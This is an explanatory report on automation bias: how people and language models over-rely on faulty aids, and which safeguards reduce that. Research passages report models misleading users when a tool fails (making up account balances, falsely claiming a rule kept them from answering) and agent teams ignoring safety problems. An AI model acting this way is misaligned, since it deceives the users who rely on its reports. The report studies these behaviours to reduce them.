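Getting people to check is also hard. In the second student experiment in the report to NASA, Skitka compared three sets of instructions. As in the first experiment, the aid gave six directives that the instruments contradicted.

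| Instructions | Average number of wrong directives followed |
|---|---|
| You can verify the aid's directives | 3.84 |
| You must verify the aid's directives | 3.31 |
| You must verify them, plus training about automation bias | 2.59 |

Only the training about automation bias made a significant difference. It described omission and commission errors and explained how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive, but this had no effect. Because the prompt appeared with both correct and incorrect directives, participants couldn't use it to tell which ones to doubt.

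Even the participants with the extra training followed 43% of the wrong directives, and they made as many omission errors as the others. A wrong directive gives people something specific to check, but to catch an event that the aid has missed, they have to keep watching the instruments without a prompt.

### Practising with an aid that fails

Bahner and colleagues warned all their students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid then handled all ten practice faults correctly for half of the students, but failed to announce two of the ten for the others. The experimenters gave feedback after each training unit to make sure these students noticed the failures.

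The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults, two of which the aid failed to announce.

| | Warned about failures | Warned and experienced failures |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |

The students who had experienced failures also watched the system more closely while the aid was silent, calling up about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the other group. By the second unannounced fault, everyone had seen the aid miss one, and the gap between the groups had almost closed. Training with failures therefore helped mainly at the first failure after training, which could be fatal in an actual spacecraft.

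However, the training did not change how many students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern. Participants who had received false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely when the aid reported nothing. People seem to learn which function of an aid is unreliable rather than become warier of the whole system, so training has to include each kind of failure.

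A good aid seldom fails, so real users get little experience of its failures on the job. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that experiencing a failure affects users more than correct outputs do. This suggests that a few planted failures could offset many successes, though perhaps not for long. Bahner and colleagues tested their students on the same day as the training, so their results don't show whether the extra vigilance would last through months of trouble-free work.

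### Making people answer for their decisions

The evidence that accountability reduces over-reliance is mixed. People who expect to justify a decision have a reason to check it first, but making pilots accountable didn't significantly help in the experiment by Mosier and colleagues. This may be because pilots feel accountable for a flight whatever an experimenter tells them.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 students on a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the experimenters held accountable. The accountable students may have checked the less reliable aid more carefully, or just ignored it more often.

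In a hiring experiment, people who were told about the system's errors checked its output more. Reminding people of their own responsibility, which doesn't tell them where the system is likely to be wrong, did not have this effect.

### Adding a second person

A second crew member should catch some of the errors that the first one misses. In Skitka's second experiment, participants missed about 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce. If two people each missed 31% and their errors were independent, both would miss about 10% of the events.

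In a crew study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons, while the other helped monitor the instruments and did two-digit multiplications to simulate a co-pilot's other work. They report that pairs were as likely as students working alone to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong directives.

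The multiplications may have kept the co-pilots too busy to help much, although real co-pilots are busy too. Another possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the job. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in three-person groups as they did alone. Professional crews also showed automation bias in a companion simulation at NASA, but that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

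Both members of each pair also watched the same aid, so both could become less vigilant when it gave no alert. Independent double reading, which many breast-screening programmes use, avoids some of this problem. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing each other's opinion, and a third reader or a discussion settles any disagreement.

Suppose each of two readers misses ten cancers in 100. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same cancer only about once in 100. But if they use the same software, and its failure to flag six cancers leads both to overlook them, the number missed by both rises to about six, even though each reader still misses only ten. To protect against the software's errors, at least one reader has to form an opinion before seeing its output.

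### Changing what the aid displays

Some aircraft compare instruments automatically and display a message when, for example, the captain's and first officer's airspeed readings disagree. Pilots no longer have to remember to compare the readings, but they still have to work out which one is right. The message also can't reveal an error that affects both instruments. In a simulator study with 15 pairs of pilots, two weather displays sometimes conflicted, and the crews trusted the aircraft's own system more but still used the other display.

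A graded alarm signals a problem and shows how likely it is to be real. Suppose that 40 of 100 alarms are genuine. With an ordinary on/off alarm, the operator knows only that each has a 40% chance of being real. A graded system might show 40 of them in red, of which 32 are genuine, and 60 in amber, of which eight are genuine. The operator can then act on a red alarm at once but investigate an amber one before acting. However, she may learn to ignore amber alarms and miss the eight genuine problems among them.

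An aid can also report its confidence in each output, so that users know when to check. In one study, 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other half saw its confidence change during the flight. The pilots who saw the changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice.

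In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023), 22 of the 23 healthcare professionals surveyed agreed that it was important to know how uncertain a model was. But a confidence figure helps only if it tends to be lower when the aid is wrong, and a high figure for a wrong answer could make over-reliance worse.

One safeguard is to give pilots information instead of recommendations. A status display describes the situation, for example by showing where ice has formed, while a command display tells the pilot what to do about it. A pilot with a status display still has to choose a response, and may notice while choosing that the information doesn't fit. In a simulator experiment with 27 pilots, accurate displays of both kinds helped pilots handle ice, but pilots with inaccurate displays did worse than those with no aid,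 and the drop was larger with command displays. Each group had only nine pilots, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Explanations of why an aid recommends something should help users spot faulty reasoning. Wysocki and colleagues tested this with a real tool that advised clinicians whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. The 23 participants decided on five invented patients with only the tool's recommendation and score, then on five more with an explanation that included a chart of the factors that had influenced the score.

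One patient in each set needed admission for a complication of cancer treatment, but the tool did not take the complication into account and recommended sending both patients home. Of the 23 participants, 15 followed the wrong advice when it came without an explanation, and 11 did when it came with one. The experiment can't show whether the explanation caused this difference, because each condition had only one wrong recommendation, the two patients were different, and everyone saw the cases in the same order.

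When participants agreed with the tool, they took a median of 48 seconds without an explanation and 38 with one. This is somewhat concerning because they may have used the explanation to confirm what they already thought, although practice could also have made them faster. A chart of the factors a tool used is also a poor guide to what it left out, which was the source of both errors here.

Other research has found that explanations can increase over-reliance. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that people rarely work through each explanation and instead take its presence as a general sign that the system is competent.

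### Thinking before the advice arrives

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that better explanations wouldn't help people who don't think about them. They turned to cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people think at the moment of decision. Hospitals already use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose.

The study compared three designs that delayed the AI's advice with two that showed it immediately. In the first, people answered before seeing the advice and could then change their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. Both immediate designs included an explanation, and one also gave a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain.

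The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals. They had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. The simulated AI named the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. The table shows what people did in those cases.

| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
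| Picked the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse than those who never saw the AI's advice. The benefit was smaller for the full decision, which included the replacement. On that measure, people followed the AI's wrong suggestion 26% of the time with cognitive forcing and 30% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

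Cognitive forcing barely changed overall accuracy. People picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with AI advice and cognitive forcing, 56% with AI advice alone, and 42% with no AI. Since cognitive forcing made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, it must have made them slightly less accurate when the AI was right. The published averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67% on those meals. Rejecting good advice therefore offset some of the gain from resisting bad advice.

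Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three versions, so their results don't show that answering first is best. But they cite an earlier study in which people made better decisions when they saw an AI's recommendation only after making their own. A person who has already answered can compare the advice with their own answer, and notices when the two conflict.

Cognitive forcing seemed to help people who enjoy demanding mental work more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their rate of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11%. Other participants' rate rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A hospital that chooses software by staff preference could therefore end up with the design that causes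 the most over-reliance.

### Withholding advice that is probably wrong

If people find it hard to reject bad advice, an aid could avoid showing it to them. In selective prediction, a system withholds outputs it identifies as likely to be wrong and asks the user to decide alone. Developers have mostly evaluated this in simulations, which assume that people decide the same way when an aid abstains as when they have no aid.

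*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians. Each treated nine hospital patients, based on real cases, who had acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none, and each condition called for its own treatment.

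The clinicians treated the first three patients without AI. For the other six, a random half of the clinicians saw a score for every condition. The rest saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any score the system withheld. The table covers only decisions where the system had identified a prediction as potentially harmful.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
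|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Gave a treatment the patient didn't need | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left out a treatment the patient needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions reduced unnecessary treatment almost to its level without AI. But clinicians still left out needed treatments as often as when they saw the wrong predictions, and significantly more often than without AI. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may harm these patients more than overtreatment.

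Clinicians may have taken the missing score to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. They had all ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but they may not have kept this in mind. Or the visible scores may have drawn their attention. A doctor who sees a high score for pneumonia and none for heart failure may treat the pneumonia and think less about the heart. People in Skitka's experiments made a similar error when they missed events that their aid didn't announce, although that aid didn't indicate when it had nothing to report.

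The increase in missed treatments was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, and two points among those who had. Experience with these tools may teach people what an abstention means. But the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, and the study was too small to test the difference properly.

The experiment tested selective prediction under favourable conditions. Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so the system withheld every wrong one. To imitate an imperfect system, they made about 11% of the withheld predictions correct ones. A real system would also let some wrong predictions through.

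Even the partial recovery in accuracy is uncertain. The main analysis compared each AI condition with no AI but did not directly test the difference between 50% and 55%. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may also have contributed to the later errors.

### How well do the results hold up?

In 2017, Lyell and colleagues concluded that interventions against automation bias had had little success. These interventions included training about the bias, prompts to verify the automation's output and exposure to automation failures. Parasuraman and Manzey had made a stronger claim in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

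Training people with automation failures does not eliminate the bias, but in some experiments it has reduced it substantially. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, such training cut the share of students who missed the first unannounced fault from 80% to 18%. A second experiment also found that the training changes how people check, for both missed faults and false diagnoses. However, both experiments came from closely connected researchers and used simulated control tasks, and nobody knows whether the effect would be as large among experienced operators.

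Skitka's training about automation bias has weaker support, because only one experiment, with students, found a benefit, and only for commission errors. Cognitive forcing has some support from more than one study, but the gain Buçinca and colleagues measured combines three designs. The evidence for status and confidence displays comes from small groups of pilots dealing with ice. Selective prediction was tested in a larger experiment, but Jabbour and colleagues mention an earlier conservation study in which it did reduce the harm from an inaccurate AI. People in that study saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, so an aid that withholds only some of its output may be the harder case.

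Support for cross-checks, disagreement messages and independent double reading comes less from experiments on automation bias than from long practice and the reasoning that independent sources are unlikely to make the same error. That reasoning holds as long as the second source is independent and someone consults it.

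## Do those safeguards work on language models?

Some safeguards work, but most of the gains are small and none removes over-reliance. The best-supported safeguard against false assurances is checking each of a tool's claims in a separate call, although this clearly helped only one of the two models tested. Explicit error messages nearly eliminate one particular mistake. Reworded prompts, reliability labels and extra training have had small effects, or have worked in one test and failed in another.

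Most safeguards for people have a rough equivalent for language models. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) tested what models do when a tool returns nothing usable, and *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) tested ways of assigning responsibility in teams of agents. The table pairs each safeguard with its nearest equivalent. The last column matters because a safeguard that makes a model reject good outputs can lose more correct answers than it saves.

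| Safeguard for people | Machine version | Tested by | Result | Cost when the tool is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent cross-check | A separate call tests each claim | Liu and Gao | Accuracy with false assurances up 12 points for one model, 6 for another | None for the first, perhaps 5 points for the second |
| Answering first | The model gives a verdict before it sees the notes | Liu and Gao | Accuracy with false assurances up 5 points | None found; true notes helped slightly more |
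| Reminders to check | An instruction to verify conflicting results | Yang and colleagues | Adoption down 5 points for search, 10 for code | None found |
| Showing how reliable the aid is | A "low reliability" label | Yang and colleagues | Adoption down 5 points | Not measured |
| Showing confidence in each output | A cue to trust or rethink a result | Xu and colleagues | Accuracy up 4.1 to 7.5 points with a working tool | None on average, but no test with a faulty tool |
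| Announcing failures | An error status instead of "ok" | Sethi and colleagues | Misleading answers in 0% of cases, against up to 45% | Not measured |
| Practice with failures | Training on wrong search results | Yang and colleagues | Adoption down 1 to 5 points with the best method | Up to 2 points |
| Withholding doubtful advice | A rule for when to use a classifier | Wang and Vemuri | No overall gain | Losses on some papers cancel gains on others |
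| Withholding doubtful advice | Rejecting results that a repeat search doesn't match | Zhang and colleagues | Up to 6 points better for one model, up to 5 worse for another | Many good results lost |
| Making someone accountable | A named safety lead | Srinivasan and colleagues | Safer systems, reliably in three of five models | More spending on treatment |

### Checking each claim in a separate call

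In a code audit, the code itself can serve as the independent source. Liu and Gao's procedure makes the model consult it by splitting the audit into two calls:

1. The pipeline breaks the analyser's notes into single claims, such as "pps_id >= 0 is checked before this access (line 12)".
2. The first call gives the model the function and the numbered claims. It asks the model to check each claim against the code and quote the line that decides it, but not to judge whether the function is safe.
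3. The model marks each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear.
4. The pipeline keeps the confirmed claims, labels the unclear ones as unconfirmed, and moves the refuted ones to a separate list of claims that the code contradicts.
5. The second call gives the model the function and the revised notes, and asks for a verdict.

On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on vulnerable functions with false assurances from 54% to 66% (*p* = 0.002). The model caught 23 flaws that it had missed with the ordinary notes and missed six that it had caught. It also disputed the notes in 114 of 141 answers, up from 56. Its accuracy with true notes stayed the same. Liu and Gao fixed the procedure and the hypothesis before running this test, so they couldn't have chosen the method after seeing that it worked on these functions.

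Qwen-plus improved from 78% to 84%, but it found flaws five percentage points less often when the notes were true. Both changes could be due to chance. If the drop is real, the first call may be causing it by rejecting true warnings, as deepseek-chat did with 45% of them in an earlier test.

The 12-point gain for deepseek-chat is larger than the harm from the false notes, since on the same functions the model had found only about six points more flaws with true notes than with false ones. The list of refuted claims therefore probably does more than cancel the false assurances. Saying that the code contradicts the check on line 12, for example, comes close to describing the flaw. Liu and Gao placed their false assurances at the flaw, but a real analyser will make some of its errors elsewhere, and refuting those should help less.

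Showing the refuted claims seems important. On the code that Liu and Gao used to develop the method, listing them raised accuracy by 13 points, while silently removing them raised it by only six. Similarly, the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment still left out needed treatments when the system withheld its wrong scores.

The check may not need to be a separate call. Liu and Gao also tried telling the model, in the audit prompt, to quote the relevant code before relying on a note. Accuracy rose by 11 points on their first set of functions, nearly as much as it later did with the separate call. But the gain could have been chance, and they didn't repeat the test on new code.

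*Grounded but Not Immune* provides better evidence for separating the steps. A one-sentence note that falsely reported an expert's verdict overturned up to 40% of the grading agents' correct verdicts. In about 70% of the cases where the note misled the two Claude graders, the grader investigated, stated the right conclusion in its own words and then gave the note's verdict anyway. These two models' error rate rose with the number of steps they took, so more investigation didn't protect them. If a model investigates in a separate call that doesn't ask for the final verdict, it has less opportunity to override its own finding.

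The sentence credited a human expert, so this was not purely deference to a machine. In a related test that varied the source, crediting an earlier AI grader had the smallest effect. Simple remedies reduced the harmful changes of verdict but also prevented some helpful ones, where the note would have corrected the grader's mistake.

### Answering before seeing the tool's output

In Liu and Gao's version of cognitive forcing, the model first audited the function without the notes. It then received the notes, a reminder that the tool was sometimes wrong, and an instruction to change its verdict only if a note it had confirmed in the code gave it a reason to.

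Answering first was the only method that made true notes measurably more useful, raising accuracy by five percentage points when the model had all of them (*p* = 0.023). With false assurances, it also raised accuracy by about five points, less than half the gain from the separate check. Combining the two methods gave a gain of six points, less than the separate check alone. These figures come from the development set, and Liu and Gao did not test the method on new code.

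Answering before reading the note can protect a model only if it would have been right on its own. Without notes, deepseek-chat found only 45% of the flaws in the first set of functions. For the other 55%, it would have answered "safe" and then read a note with the same wrong answer. People face the same limit, but they are usually more skilled at the tasks in which cognitive forcing has been tried.

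Even the small gain is hard to interpret, because the model answered first, read a warning and had to quote the code, and any of these extra instructions could have helped.

### Instructions to be careful

Telling people to verify an aid's directives does little, and the same is broadly true of models. Liu and Gao's most promising instruction shows how misleading a single test can be. They changed each assurance from "holds here" to "to verify: the tool reports", which turned a statement of fact into a claim for the model to check. Accuracy with false assurances rose from 64% to 82% on 83 functions, as the model caught 16 flaws it had previously missed and missed one it had previously caught. If the wording had no effect, the chance of such a result would be about one in a thousand, even after correcting for the four methods tried.

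They then repeated the test on new code. Accuracy rose from 38% to 45%, with ten flaws gained and five lost, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.30). False assurances did less harm on the new functions, so there was less accuracy to recover. But Liu and Gao attribute much of the drop in improvement to selection, because they had chosen the best of four methods on the same functions they used to measure its benefit.

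Removing the analyser's assurances altogether didn't help when they were false, and it lowered the detection of flaws by ten percentage points when they were true.

Yang and colleagues tried three instructions on six models. The first told the model to compare tool results with what it already knew, the second to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, and the third to report conflicts to the user. The table shows the models' accuracy when the tool was right and how often they adopted its results when it was wrong.

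| Instruction | Search right: accuracy | Search wrong: adopted | Code right: accuracy | Code wrong: adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 75.4% | 99.8% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 90.9% | 67.6% | 100.0% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 94.2% | 70.0% | 99.9% | 30.4% |
| Report conflicts | 93.3% | 72.0% | 99.9% | 38.6% |

The instruction to compare reduced adoption of wrong results the most for search, but it also made the models reject some correct results. In the best case, where every wrong result the models stopped adopting became a correct answer, the instruction would gain 7.8 correct answers per 100 wrong search results and lose 3.3 per 100 right ones. It would then increase the total number of correct answers only if more than about 30% of the search results were wrong, and few developers would use a search engine with that error rate.

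The instruction to verify did not have this drawback. It also reduced how often models adopted a sub-agent's false claims, from 39.0% to 35.2%. The benefit may be larger in practice, because in this test repeating a search or a program only confirmed the error. The extra calls could reveal the right answer if they used a second source that doesn't share the first one's faults.

Zhang and colleagues warned two small models that tool feedback might be unreliable. The models' scores on Wikipedia questions rose by 1.4 to 5.7 points when between 30% and 70% of the evidence was misleading. These gains are small compared with the roughly 40 points the models lost when all of the evidence was misleading.

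### Labels and confidence

Telling models how reliable a tool is had a small effect in one study. Yang and colleagues attached reliability labels to wrong search results and told six models to consider the labels. The average adoption rate was 75.4% with no label, 74.9% with the label "High" and 70.3% with the label "Low". All six models adopted fewer wrong results under "Low" than under "High".

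But the models responded far too weakly. They adopted 71.5% of the wrong results when the stated reliability was 0.10 and 73.7% when it was 0.95. A source that is right one time in ten should rarely override an answer the model knows. Labels naming the source as Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X made even less difference, with average adoption rates between 71.1% and 72.4%. Since Yang and colleagues put the labels only on wrong results, the test can't show whether "Low" would also make models reject correct ones.

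The wording of the output may matter more. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, a note asserting an error influenced Claude Sonnet 4.6 much more than a request to check for one, and "definitely" influenced it more than "might". A false note also had about half as much effect in the middle of the record as in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work changed about a tenth of correct verdicts.

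A system can also estimate confidence separately for each output. Xu and colleagues' method, published in April 2026, does this for models that solve mathematics problems by writing programs. It looks at how confidently the model wrote the program, on the theory that hesitant code usually follows incomplete reasoning. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the highest probabilities that the model assigned at each of the program's *n* tokens, the confidence score is their geometric mean:

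*C* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

The geometric mean is sensitive to a few doubtful tokens. A 20-token program with 19 tokens at 99% and one at 30% scores 0.93. If the score is at least 0.96, the system inserts a sentence into the model's reasoning stating that the model should believe the result. Otherwise, the inserted sentence states that the model should consider improving the code or changing its approach.

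For all eight open models, average accuracy on five sets of problems rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points. The largest gain was in a 32-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy rose from 61.7% to 69.2%. The four models with published running costs also generated 5% to 11% less text with the method, because they wrote less text disputing correct results. Accuracy fell when Xu and colleagues set the threshold much lower or higher.

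Xu and colleagues' method mainly remedies under-reliance. Its score measures the model's confidence in the program it wrote, not whether the executor ran the program properly. In Yang and colleagues' code test, a model might write a simple, correct program with high confidence and then receive a corrupted number, which the method would lead it to accept. The method also requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full.

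### When the tool reports that it has failed

When a failure is visible in a tool's output, models handle it much better if the tool also reports an error. Sethi and colleagues built 1,024 questions about fictional company records, such as the balance of a bank account. The model had to call a tool, which always returned an unusable result. Two of the eight kinds of failure had the status "error". The other six had the status "ok", but the value was missing, garbled, outdated or blacked out.

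An honest answer would be that the account service had returned an unreadable value. Sethi and colleagues counted an answer as dishonest if the model made up a balance, repeated the unusable text as the balance, or falsely claimed that a rule or a missing ability kept it from answering. Their main analysis covers the 688 questions the tool was designed to answer.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model studied most closely, gave no dishonest answers in 172 cases with an error status, though the true rate could be as high as about 2%. When the status was "ok", it gave dishonest answers in 45.3% of cases with redacted values, 23.3% with garbled values, 18.6% with outdated values and 3.5% with results cut off before the value. The model seems to have relied on the status and often failed to notice that the value was useless.

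The 45.3% includes both answers that invented a number and answers that only repeated the redacted placeholder. Repeating the placeholder is closer to automation bias than inventing a number is, but it would mislead fewer users.

A short addition to the prompt removed most of these errors. It required the model to write whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. The overall rate of dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, with 92 answers improving and one getting worse. With two other instructions, which told the model to verify the result but didn't require this line, the rates were 4.51% and 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that a model needs a permitted alternative to answering. However, the successful instruction also lists most of the benchmark's kinds of failure, including redacted placeholders and unreadable text, which may explain some of its success.

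The same addition helped with the standard prompts of three frameworks for building agents. With CrewAI's prompt, for example, the rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1%. None of the nine frameworks the researchers examined had a prompt covering what to do when a tool fails.

Every result in the benchmark was unusable, so it can't show how often the status line might lead a model to reject usable results. A model that wrote "FAILED" every time would get a perfect score, even though it would also reject every usable result. The line also probably wouldn't help with a plausible error. For example, search results that wrongly name Albert II as the first animal in orbit don't look like a failed retrieval.

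Error messages can be wrong. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies tools that carry out an action but then return an error or a timeout. An agent that acts on the message may repeat the action, such as by ordering the same medicine twice. The proposed remedy is a small program around the tool that checks whether the action has already taken effect before the agent tries again. In the paper's tests, this made agents more reliable without changing the model.

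### Training on wrong outputs

Practising with an aid that fails was one of the most effective safeguards for people. Comparable training has helped models much less, at least at the small scale Yang and colleagues tried.

Their best method trained a model on pairs of responses to the same wrong search result, teaching it to prefer the response that resisted the error. Adoption of wrong results fell by 4.7 percentage points for Qwen3-30B, 1.4 for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.1 for Gemma-4-31B. Accuracy when the search results were correct also fell, by 1.7, 0.7 and 0.3 points respectively. Even in the best case, the training would improve Qwen's overall accuracy only if more than about a quarter of its search results were wrong.

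Rewarding models for correct answers, whether the search results were right or wrong, largely preserved accuracy. But it reduced adoption only for Qwen and slightly increased it for the other two models. Training on successful examples, including some in which the model resisted wrong results, lowered accuracy with correct results by two to nine points in all three models.

The search test may not be a fair test of whether training helps, because a model could resist only by trusting its memory over all of its evidence. The students who practised with a failing aid could watch their instruments more closely. Training worked better in Gan and colleagues' X-ray study, where the agent had several classifiers to compare.

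Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by directly changing the models' activations, with mixed results. A small change made Qwen3-30B more accurate when the code executor was wrong and no less accurate when it was right. The other two models adopted fewer of the executor's errors, but their accuracy didn't rise correspondingly, so they must often have replaced the wrong number with another wrong answer. The strongest change made all three less accurate even when the executor worked. The method requires the ability to alter a model's activations, and the right strength differs from model to model.

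### Rejecting doubtful outputs

A system can also control when the model sees or uses a tool's output. Wang and Vemuri tried this with their classifier of research papers. If more than 40% of a paper's labelled neighbours shared one category, a simple rule used the neighbours' categories instead of the classifier.

Accuracy rose from 71% to 83% on papers whose neighbours really were similar. It fell from 29% to 18% on papers with few similar neighbours, and from 44% to 41% on those in between. Overall accuracy went from 48.1% to 47.5%. An early run showed a gain of seven percentage points, but it used the same sample that Wang and Vemuri had used to choose the 40% threshold, and the gain disappeared over five samples.

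A trained selector that also used the classifier's confidence did no better than a well-tuned version of the simple rule. Wang and Vemuri estimate that such signals can close at most about a third of the gap to a perfect selector, so more complex rules are unlikely to help much without better information about when the classifier is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that needs no knowledge of the subject. It ran every search twice and passed on the result only if the two texts were similar. Otherwise, the model received a message that the search had found nothing. The filter let no misleading results through in the tests that measured this, but it threw away many good ones. When 30% of results were misleading, it accepted about half of all results, as expected, because two independent results are both good only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7).

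The filter's effect depended on how well the model could answer without the tool. Qwen2.5-7B gained between 0.5 and 5.9 points, while Llama-3.1-8B, which could answer almost none of the questions unaided, lost between 1.7 and 4.8. The same pattern appeared within Qwen's results. When 70% of tool results were misleading, the filter raised Qwen's success rate by 27 percentage points on the 73 questions the model could answer from memory. It made no clear difference on the other 227, since rejecting a bad answer helps only if the model or someone else has a better one.

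### Putting one agent in charge

Srinivasan and colleagues studied responsibility in teams of agents. In one task, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. With 28 septic patients in a test group of 100, catching 95% means treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each, so the average can't be lower than $1,445.

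A single agent usually favoured safety more than a team did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to check for safety problems in the system as a whole, and when they found one, they more often ignored it or treated it as someone else's job.

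Telling each agent that it was personally responsible, the obvious remedy for human programmers, didn't reliably work. Neither did having agents review each other's work. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, closed the gap in three of the five models. Only combining a safety lead with a written safety specification worked reliably in all five. The task was built so that catching more cases meant spending more on treatment.

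This result suggests that agents may accept another agent's finished part without testing how it works with the other parts. It isn't a direct test of automation bias, because nobody gave the agents false outputs. If agents do skip this testing, assigning one agent to test the combined work is more promising than giving every agent a reminder. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models.

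### What a pipeline builder can justify today

The easiest improvement is to have an ordinary program, outside the model, change a tool's status from "ok" to "error" when the value it returns is empty, redacted or outdated. Sethi and colleagues' results suggest that the model will then usually report the failure. Valid values pass through unchanged, so this should have almost no downside when the tool works. For orders, payments and other actions, the program should also check whether the action took effect before the agent tries again.

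If the model can read what a tool's claims refer to, checking each claim separately is worth testing, especially for assurances, though it takes about twice as many calls. Liu and Gao found no loss with true notes for deepseek-chat, but their margin of error allows for a loss of up to four percentage points. If the loss were that large, the 12-point gain with misleading notes would outweigh it only if more than about a quarter of the notes were misleading. A builder with a reliable analyser therefore needs to test more true notes than false ones.

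An instruction to verify conflicting results is also reasonable, because it takes almost no effort to add and did not reduce accuracy in Yang and colleagues' tests. It can't be the main protection, since even with it the models adopted 70% of the wrong search results. Reliability labels, small-scale training and rules for ignoring a tool have too little support for a builder to rely on them without evidence from the builder's own pipeline. That evidence has to come from cases that weren't used to choose the method. Otherwise, the measured gain may disappear on new cases, as most of the 18-point gain from the reworded notes did.

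A bare risk score is harder to protect against because it contains no specific claim that a separate call could test. The hospital could instead run the language model without the score and request a review whenever either system suspects sepsis. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, that the classifier is right for 95% of both sick and healthy patients and the language model for 90% of both, and that their errors are independent. Compared with using the classifier alone, using both would reduce the expected number of missed cases from 2.5 to 0.25 but increase unnecessary reviews from about 48 to about 138.

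That is roughly 40 extra reviews for each extra case caught, which is worthwhile only if missing a case is more than 40 times as bad as an unnecessary review. The hospital could reduce the number of extra reviews by letting the model overrule a low score only when the chart is very clear, as it is for the 71-year-old woman. It would first have to confirm, on its own patients, that the model is right when it is that certain.
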